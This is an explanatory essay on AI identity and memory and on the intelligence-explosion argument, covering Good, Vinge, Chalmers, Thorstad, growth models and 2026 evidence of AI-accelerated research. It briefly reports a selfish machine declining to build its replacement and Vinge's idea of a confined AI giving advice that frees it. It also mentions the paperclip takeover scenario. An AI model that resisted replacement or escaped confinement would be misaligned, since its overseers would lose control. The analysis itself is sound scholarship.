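A thousand pupils could use the same model as a tutor at the same time. Their conversations would all run on the same parameters, so the tutor would have the same traits in each, at least at the start. If it mocks a girl's wrong answer in one conversation and then apologises, does the tutor in the other 999 have anything to be sorry for? We could say that there is one tutor, which gives a thousand lessons at once and remembers none of them the next day, or that each conversation has its own tutor, which exists only for that forty-minute lesson. Both are reasonable ways to talk about the tutor's traits, but neither gives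 it much of a life story.

Lasting memory would change this more than a better personality would. If each pupil's tutor had a record of their lessons, it could keep a promise it made last week, or remember that the girl stopped asking questions after it mocked her. Over a year of living at the pupils' pace, the thousand tutors would come to have different pasts, as Chiang's copied digients do.

A record alone might not be enough. If Nadia lost her memory, a diary could tell her what she had done to the boy, but she might read it as a story about a stranger. To count as part of the tutor's own story, the episode with the girl should affect how it treats other pupils, including in situations the notes don't mention. Developers could test this by taking two copies of one tutor, giving each a record of very different years, and introducing both to the same new pupil. If the copies behaved differently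 only when the pupil brought up something in the notes, they would have information about a past without having been changed by it. Continual learning might produce a deeper change, since the lessons would alter the network itself.

Memory would also let a character change for the worse. A tutor that spent a year with a hostile pupil might become bitter, as a person might. The company would then probably delete its memory of that year or restore an earlier copy, which would be sensible if children depended on the tutor. But the tutor would then never have to live with anything it had done. Nadia became a better teacher partly because she couldn't go back to the day before she read out the marks.

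## The singularity: what the word means and what the argument assumes

Most people who talk about a technological singularity today have in mind a loop in which an AI researches how to build better AI and produces a better researcher, though the word has other meanings too. The loop could continue even if a company restored an earlier copy of the AI researcher every night, as long as somebody saved the results. Doing the same to an AI tutor would lose much more, because the tutor would never have much of a life story.

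### Three ideas with one name

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) follows Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, in sorting uses of the word into three schools.

The *accelerating change* school follows Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word popular. He argues that people use each generation of technology to build the next one sooner, so the pace of change keeps rising along a curve that we can extend into the future. He expected human-level AI by 2030. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions that Modis found the historical evidence for this view lacking in scientific rigour.

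The *event horizon* school follows the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA symposium, described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This would happen when something more intelligent than people arrived. Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads, and that a mind that did this much faster and better would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. He described four routes to that point: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. John von Neumann had spoken of a singularity in the 1950s, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress getting faster.

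The *intelligence explosion* comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then produce a machine with the intelligence of a baby, and spending slightly more would produce one with that of a baby Newton. People would train this last machine much as they train a baby, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

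Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) reduced this to a few lines, which Chalmers quotes as the basic argument for a singularity. Good defines an *ultraintelligent* machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

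Each of these ideas can come true without the others. Imagine three possible futures for a national weather service.

In one scenario, human engineers use each generation of computers to help design the next, which takes them two years, then eighteen months, then a year. Forecasts reach further ahead each time, and the director can work out long in advance when they will reach two weeks. Change is accelerating but predictable, and no machine is designing its own successor.

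In another, technology has hardly changed for decades when a lucky accident produces a single machine far more intelligent than any person. Neither the machine nor anybody else can build a better one, so there is no explosion. There is still a horizon, because the machine begins advising the government and soon nobody can say what the country will be like in five years.

In the last case, AI systems design better AI systems for twenty generations, but they run in a sealed building and the service lets them send out only the next day's forecast. The forecasts become almost perfect, as everyone expected, and life outside goes on at its usual pace.

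Vinge thought that nobody could keep such an AI confined to a building. He argued that if you were locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly than you do, you could surely, over a few years of your own time, come up with helpful advice for them that happened to set you free. This is a reason to expect an explosion to bring a horizon, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other. The falling price of AI, for instance, shows rapid change but doesn't show that AI is designing better AI.

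Good's meaning matters most now. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that AI pioneers warned in September 2026 that the world wasn't ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion", which is Good's term. Good's predicted dates were too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

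### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers wanted to state Good's argument precisely enough that a critic would have to say which step was wrong. He uses *AI* for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and *AI+* for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

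1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities.

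For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should manage it faster. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Chen and colleagues think human-level AI has already arrived, and even most of their critics expect it sooner than Chalmers did.

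The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, and neither is simulating a brain neuron by neuron, since a more exact copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, and the scale claim would support that, because if more computation and data had brought AI to the human level, it would be odd for the gains to stop exactly there.

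The third premise is Good's loop. Suppose that people build a system more intelligent than themselves by some ratio $\delta$. Chalmers then assumes a *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The new system can therefore build one that is ahead of it by the same ratio, and so on. Reaching 100 times human intelligence takes

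$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln \delta}$$

generations, rounded up. That is 49 generations if each is 10% more intelligent than the last and 12 if each is 50% more intelligent, whereas gains that halved every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, would never add up to more than about 21%.

Chalmers also lists what could go wrong.

| Obstacle | How it would stop an explosion |
|---|---|
| Structural | People are already near the limit of possible intelligence, or can't build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain is smaller than the one before |
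| Correlation | The ability that explodes, such as programming, doesn't bring along the abilities people care about |
| Situational | A war, an accident or a shortage of energy or money prevents the work |
| Motivational | People or machines don't want to build the next system, or somebody stops them |

Only the situational and motivational obstacles count as defeaters. If anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater, the argument would establish only the trivial claim that a singularity will occur unless something prevents it.

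Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely. One is that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. Good worried about this in 1962 and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Vinge doubted that people would hold back, because any country that banned such machines would ensure that somebody else got them first. Cadets and staff at West Point told Chalmers they thought the US government wouldn't try to prevent the machines' development, for much the same reason.

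### Five assumptions

Good's few lines, and most popular versions of the argument, take five things for granted.

1. Intelligence is something that a system can have more of.
2. The ability to make minds grows with intelligence.
3. People and machines can keep extending the methods without reaching a ceiling.
4. Gains in one skill bring the other skills along.
5. Nothing outside the machine stops the process.

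Good considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that it doesn't. Whether better AI researchers keep making proportionately better AI depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Factories, power supplies and people could also limit their progress. The argument also makes assumptions about what intelligence is, namely that a mind can have more or less of it and that one skill brings others with it.

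### Is there one thing to have more of?

After hearing Chalmers give an early version of the argument in a talk, a critic at Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The definitions in the 2010 paper partly answer this complaint, but the comparison with a mouse still assumes that people, mice and machines all fall on one scale.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who work with a Google research team, describe intelligence as "high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity". They find even "human-level" unclear, because what a person can do depends so much on other people. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, and the system he worked in was more intelligent than he was. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came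 from language, then from writing, law and bureaucracy. They expect the next to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, not from one enormous mind.

They see the same thing happening inside single models. In an earlier study, their group found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working as a kind of debate, in which different voices raise questions and objections. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and rewarding a model only for correct answers made it debate more. By strengthening the debate, the researchers showed that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems.

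This is good evidence that debate improves reasoning, but poor evidence that powerful AI must consist of many minds, because the whole debate took place inside one model. Evans and colleagues also say that earlier leaps in intelligence did not come from better brains, and cite Robin Dunbar's work on primates. But Dunbar found that species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex for the size of their brain, so in primates the individual brains changed along with the societies.

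An intelligence made up of many agents could also explode. If a million AI agents together designed a better generation of agents, and those designed a better one again, Good's argument would apply to the group as a whole. Good had already written in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several. Evans and colleagues have a stronger case against the idea that a single machine would leave everyone behind, at least for as long as AI needs people as partners. But they also write that the intelligence explosion is, in a very real sense, already here in people's daily work with AI, which applies Good's phrase to something much closer to Kurzweil's accelerating change.

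There is a formal way to put all systems on one scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a system by its performance across every task that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the system, each $\mu$ is a task, $V_\mu(\pi)$ is how well the system does at that task, and $K(\mu)$ is the task's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses this score to describe intelligence as a continuum. It runs from today's systems past the human level to a theoretical maximum that real machines can only approach.

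The score shows that a single scale is possible, but not that it is the right one for this argument. We can average any set of abilities. A decathlon gives each athlete one total, but we can't tell from it who would make the best coach. Good's loop requires systems with higher scores to be better at designing AI, which is only one of infinitely many tasks in the sum and not a simple one. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every task.

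One of two better replies is that we can recognize very large differences without an exact scale. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. It would have to do this in practically every field. Such a system would be ahead of people however we weighted the tasks.

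Chalmers's own reply is to leave intelligence out of the argument, so that nobody has to define it. If people can build machines with more of some ability $G$ than they have themselves, and a machine with more $G$ can build machines with proportionately more $G$, then $G$ explodes by the same arithmetic as before. Chalmers suggests programming ability for $G$, and skill at AI research would also work.

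Speed isn't a substitute for $G$. Vinge called a human-like mind that only runs very fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of dog life at high speed would lead a dog's mind to any human insight. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes a virtual world in which everyone speeds up together. Progress might feel normal to those inside, and people outside would be too slow to recognise an increase in intelligence, so it is unclear in what sense intelligence has increased.

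Intelligence is therefore probably not a single quantity in the strict sense, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require it to be. If it isn't, the argument depends more on whether other abilities rise along with $G$.

### Does skill at programming bring the rest?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine ordered to make paperclips. It uses up the planet's resources, and nobody can stop it because it is better than people at planning and persuasion. Stinson replies that this is a slippery slope argument, which fails if any step in the chain fails. Stinson argues that each generation of machines would need better social and practical skills than the last, and that better programming doesn't supply them.

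Stinson supports this with research on people. In one study, the qualities that correlated best with programming ability were openness, conscientiousness and introversion, and IT is among the school subjects least correlated with general intelligence. A machine that relied on human helpers would have to motivate and coordinate them in every country, and any group whose language it didn't know could plan an uprising in secret. Stinson also suggests that an AI as good with words as with code might choose not to program, which Chalmers would call a motivational defeater.

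The studies of programmers are weak evidence about machines. Chalmers warns that abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines, and vice versa. The point about languages also looks dated, at least for languages with plenty of written text, since a single model now handles many more of them than any human organiser could. But AI's record broadly supports Stinson, since AI has been much better at mathematics than at reading pictures.

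However, only skill at AI research has to improve at every step for an explosion to continue. A machine might need social skill to take over the world, but it wouldn't need it to design a slightly better machine.

Chalmers also points out that explosive growth in one ability can lead to growth in another even if the two aren't directly correlated, as long as the first is correlated with the ability to build systems that have the second. For example, a research system with no tact might discover how to train a tactful one.

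But piano makers do need pianists to tell them how an instrument plays. Similarly, a research system would need to see how people reacted to its new systems to find out whether they had become more tactful. It couldn't check that as it checks a proof, and some reactions take months. So an explosion in research ability could improve other abilities too, but those that only people can judge would probably lag behind. Chalmers suggested that intelligence might correlate well with a capacity to calculate and less well with a capacity for wisdom. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) also expects any superintelligence produced this way to be "jagged", far ahead of people in some respects and not in others.

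An intelligence explosion limited to some abilities could still have enormous effects, since developing better chemistry or weapons doesn't require better social skills. Stinson's objection works well against the claim that a machine good at programming must be good at everything, including outwitting humanity, but it is much weaker against the claim that skill at AI research could lead to runaway improvement in that skill.

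### What an explosion needs from a mind

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at *every* intellectual activity, but his argument only requires it to surpass them at designing machines, since each machine could then design a better one.

Suppose a company could make a million copies of Jax, the digient from Chiang's novella. Each would understand what a cup is and have a personality formed over years with people who cared about him. The company would have a million new minds, but there would be no intelligence explosion unless Jax turned out to have a gift for AI research. A system that had never encountered a cup, forgot everything overnight except its saved results, and had almost no character might start an explosion if it invented better training methods than any human researcher.

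Chalmers allows for this in his argument, where he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. Even if Searle is right and the second system understands nothing, its successors could be just as capable.

The objection that a mind needs a body, a childhood or a life story does not count against the singularity, even if it is correct. The claim that a human-level mind is only a matter of scale does not imply a singularity either, because scaling up present methods could produce such a mind that was no better than people at improving AI, or too expensive to run in large numbers.

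This also answers one of the objections to a singularity listed in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Toby Walsh's question of why human-level intelligence should be a special threshold. For Chalmers it need not be, since a system well below the human level overall could begin the process if it could improve itself or design something better. The important threshold is the ability to make a system that is better than its maker at making such systems.

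The two debates overlap at one point, because AI research might need some of what the critics think is missing. Much of the work happens in software, where a system can act, see the result and correct its mistakes within minutes without a robot arm. Choosing which experiments are worth running is harder to learn this way. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful, which suggests that present systems are weak at something AI research requires. If good judgement of this kind takes years of seeing which ideas work out, the critics' point about experience would count against an explosion, and would be a better argument for sceptics than the one about cups.

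### Routes that need no self-improvement

Superintelligence could also arrive without Good's loop. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), written for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, lists four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling models and data, shifts to a new technological paradigm, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement.

For scaling, the longer report by Genewein and colleagues multiplies three yearly trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computation. The product is roughly elevenfold growth per year, which they round down to tenfold. After ten years, there would be ten billion times as much *effective computation*, enough to run more copies of an AI system than there are people for every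 copy that can run today.

Spending may well stop growing so fast, but the report estimates that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work would still fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computation today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues call the result *cognitive industrialization*. It would make today's abilities very cheap without itself producing superhuman ones, though it would also make larger training runs more affordable.

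A paradigm shift would mean replacing or adding to present neural networks. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives new architectures and world models as examples. If LeCun's world models succeeded and kept improving, they could also lead to superintelligence. Someone who doubts that scaling current methods is enough therefore has no particular reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible.

Coordination is the pathway closest to Evans and colleagues' view. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that even AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. AI agents would have an advantage over people in sharing knowledge. Good noted in 1962 that human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow, but Genewein and colleagues add that identical copies of a model can share what each has learned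 directly, as changes to their parameters. Vinge's point about the dog still applies to coordination as well as to speed. A million dogs wouldn't discover calculus, and a million copies of a system would become superintelligent only if their combined work went beyond what any of them could do alone, which the example of the Sumerian scribes suggests is possible.

Several of these pathways could operate at once, and AI that helped with research would speed up all of them. Without that help, progress would depend on human researchers and their budgets, and superintelligence would probably take longer to arrive. People might still be no better at predicting what it would do, so it could still bring Vinge's horizon. A government that watched only for signs of AI improving itself could fail to notice that superintelligence was approaching.

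## The assumption that improvement speeds up improvement

Good's loop can start without causing runaway progress. Better AI makes research faster, but research also gets harder as people and machines use up the easy ideas. The pace of progress depends on which effect is larger.

In the simplest model, this depends on one number, $r$. Let $S$ be the quality of a company's software, measured by how much AI work it gets out of a fixed set of chips. If $S$ doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Let $r$ be the number of times $S$ doubles each time total research effort since the field began doubles. Now suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips.

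Each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are there to do it. So the time per doubling changes by a factor of

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

Ten doublings multiply quality by about a thousand. If the first takes a year, the model gives these results:

| $r$ | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
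|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

With $r = 2$, the tenth doubling takes 16 days, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so the model must fail before then, but it could still be roughly right for the first ten doublings.

Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that formulas like this make a singularity look too easy to reach, because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, somebody has to design and train a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If $T_n$ is now the length of the $n$th generation and $\Delta A_n$ is the gain in ability it brings, ability grows without limit by a fixed date only if

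$$\sum_n T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_n \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The first condition requires generation times to shrink quickly towards zero. If they can't fall below a month, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. But improvement could still be too fast for people to keep up with easily. If the first month doubled $S$, the second quadrupled it and the third multiplied it by sixteen, $S$ would grow 128-fold in three months.

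### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow.

Thorstad thinks a long period of accelerating growth is so implausible to begin with that the claim needs very strong evidence. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such models to a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and 2026 is ending with a little over eight billion people.

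This is a good reason to distrust a curve based only on past growth. But thousandfold improvements are less unusual in AI than in most fields. At the 13-fold yearly rate that Roodman and Bye measured, the price of reaching a given test score falls a thousandfold in about two years and eight months. The unusual part of the claim is that the pace would keep rising, and a moderate version of that needs less evidence than Bostrom's. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that if AI fully automated AI research, there would be about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten.

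Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish in the shallows are caught first and the remaining ones are deeper and shrewder. In the United States, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold.

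In Good's loop, though, each improvement adds to the capacity for further research. The loop speeds up if that capacity grows faster than improvements get harder to find, and Thorstad's example of chips suggests that it could. Over the 43 years in that example, chip capacity doubled about 21 times. Keeping up the pace took about eighteen times as much research effort, or just over four doublings. If total effort grew at a similar rate, then $r$, the number of times capacity doubles for each doubling of total effort, was roughly 5. Growth didn't run away because people did the research, and their number didn't double each time chip capacity did. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't show that $r$ is below 1.

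Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. This is a strong reason to expect acceleration to stop eventually, but a weaker reason to expect it to stop soon. Ten years of progress in one would be an enormous change, and researchers would have good reason to try to speed up the remaining tenth.

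Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors can't become smaller than atoms, and factories and power stations take years to build. These limits would stop a loop that depended on better chips, but they matter less if AI improves software that runs on chips companies already own. Software must have limits too, though nobody knows how far away they are.

His last objection is that large improvements in a machine's components bring much smaller improvements in its intelligence. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies hardware capacity by about 33 million, but it would be strange to say that computers have become 33 million times as intelligent in that time. Part of the answer is that such comparisons depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. As Ord notes, chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate in Elo points, the usual chess rating. But every 400 points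 multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

The model above avoids this problem by counting AI labour instead of intelligence, but a version of the objection still applies. Ten times as many AI researchers may not do ten times as much research, because they may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

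### Is r greater than one?

Eth and Davidson (2025) made the best-known attempt to answer this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They imagine AI systems that can do all of AI R&D, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. Soon after such systems exist, companies could run far more of them than there are leading human researchers today, so progress would speed up at once. Whether it kept speeding up would depend on $r$.

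To estimate $r$, they compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort. For example, if software quality doubled every eight months while the number of researchers doubled every sixteen, $r$ would be 2. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. On their model, AI could then become far more advanced within months, even on a fixed set of chips.

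"Probably" is needed because *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that range from below 1 to above it. The measures of effort and software quality are also poor. Davidson and Houlden's paper does not provide independent support, because it relies heavily on the same estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, published in 2024, as Eth and Davidson's paper does.

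Another weakness of the historical record is that companies hired more researchers and bought more chips during the same years. This makes it hard to tell what the researchers would have achieved with the chips they started with, and an explosion in software alone would have to happen without more chips.

### Whether research needs more chips

Researchers think of ideas and write code, and chips run the experiments that show which ideas work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, suggests that the speed of research depends on the two roughly like this:

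$$\text{speed} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computation})^{0.45}$$

If labour doubles while the chips stay the same, research goes only 1.46 times as fast. With $r = 2$, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, so each one takes 0.97 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.71. Ten doublings take 8.6 years instead of 3.3, and $r$ has to be above 1.8, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate.

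Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling software quality doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that the same chips can run, the original result holds again. They argue similarly that training each new generation could take months but might become faster as methods improve.

This reply works if small experiments are enough. It works less well if an idea shows its value only in the largest models. Companies tend to make those models as large as their chips allow, so better software leads to bigger experiments instead of more of them. The transformer is an example of such an idea, since its advantage grew with scale. Nobody knows how many of the remaining ideas are like that.

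Greenblatt's formula may also overstate what labour can do, because it assumes that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. The two may be more like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless on their own. Thomas Kwa uses that comparison in a METR research note on the similar question of whether writing more code helps if the rest of a researcher's job doesn't get faster.

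Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, this makes each of them about $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$ times as productive, and by Greenblatt's formula it makes research 1.77 times as fast. If coding and other work were useful only in fixed proportion to each other, sensible researchers would have at most doubled the amount of code they wrote.

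Kwa's answer depends on the extra code being worth writing. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people may ask it for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

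The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent a small team, working the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees, to the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

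METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. On that index, the score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

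The result depends on the method of analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the rise to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the comparison hides some of its progress. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models.

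METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that experiments use computation too. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more chips to test their extra ideas. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

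The difference matters for what would happen without new chips. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9, METR guesses that about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 came from AI, while Tadepalli estimates less than 0.45. But the effects of AI and the extra chips are hard to separate, because AI supplied ideas that made the chips more useful.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

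Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the speedup had already passed 2.

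Anthropic had reasons to want either answer. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Passing 2 also has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, which defines "dramatic acceleration" as AI making progress about twice as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

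### What a doubled pace implies

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times.

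Cotra adds that Anthropic has also been using up easy ideas faster for months, so today's speed-up may have to be about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, but METR's trial with programmers is a reason for caution about such reports.

This surprised people who follow the subject closely. In April, Greenblatt had written in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a fourfold speed-up was very unlikely to have happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected overall progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

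Still, we can't tell from a doubled pace whether $r$ is above 1. When AI takes over tasks that people used to do, the amount of labour jumps, so progress speeds up for a while under almost any value of $r$. If $r$ is 0.5, the extra researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and progress slows down again. By Cotra's own reasoning, researchers must keep getting faster to hold the pace at double, so a company whose researchers stayed ten times as fast as before would gradually fall below it.

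METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life". In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said it had not reached that point. People are still part of the loop at Anthropic, while the simple model describes what would happen once they no longer were.

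### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but estimates that the effect would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. For the process to sustain itself, each improvement must lead to another at least as large. Suppose that today each leads to another only a fifth as large. A 10% improvement in AI would then lead to another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%, which is a useful gain but not an explosion.

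Naam's reasons overlap with Thorstad's. Ideas get harder to find, and keeping the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also argues that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, and he saw no signs of runaway acceleration.

Naam's last point has held up least well. He published his article in September, and METR's study appeared in November with data on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that people who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included. Naam's other points still hold, because a loop can be strong enough to double the pace once but too weak to keep raising it.

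Two METR economists are less willing to rule anything out. In a research note, METR (2026), they list several things that could end an acceleration, such as shortages of data, computation or experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say the most uncertain part of their model is how much an improvement in AI speeds up algorithmic progress. Any estimate of the loop's strength, including Naam's, depends on that figure.

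In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development without setting off an intelligence explosion. He argues that the more agents and computation a company uses on a problem, the more repetition and waste there will be. He therefore expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In the model's terms, each doubling of AI labour would produce much less than a doubling of useful effort.

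Mathematics gives some reason to doubt that waste and used-up ideas will always keep improvement from speeding up. Mathematicians had spent decades on many of the problems that AI solved in 2026, so the easy ideas were presumably gone, but the rate of solutions rose sharply. AI research may have a similar backlog of ideas that people never had time to try. However, a proof doesn't require experiments on thousands of chips, and a computer can often check it at once. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that ideas are running out than against the claim that chips are the bottleneck.

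### What forecasters expect, and what would decide between them

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolate trends that are only about a year old, so they show what would happen if those trends continued.

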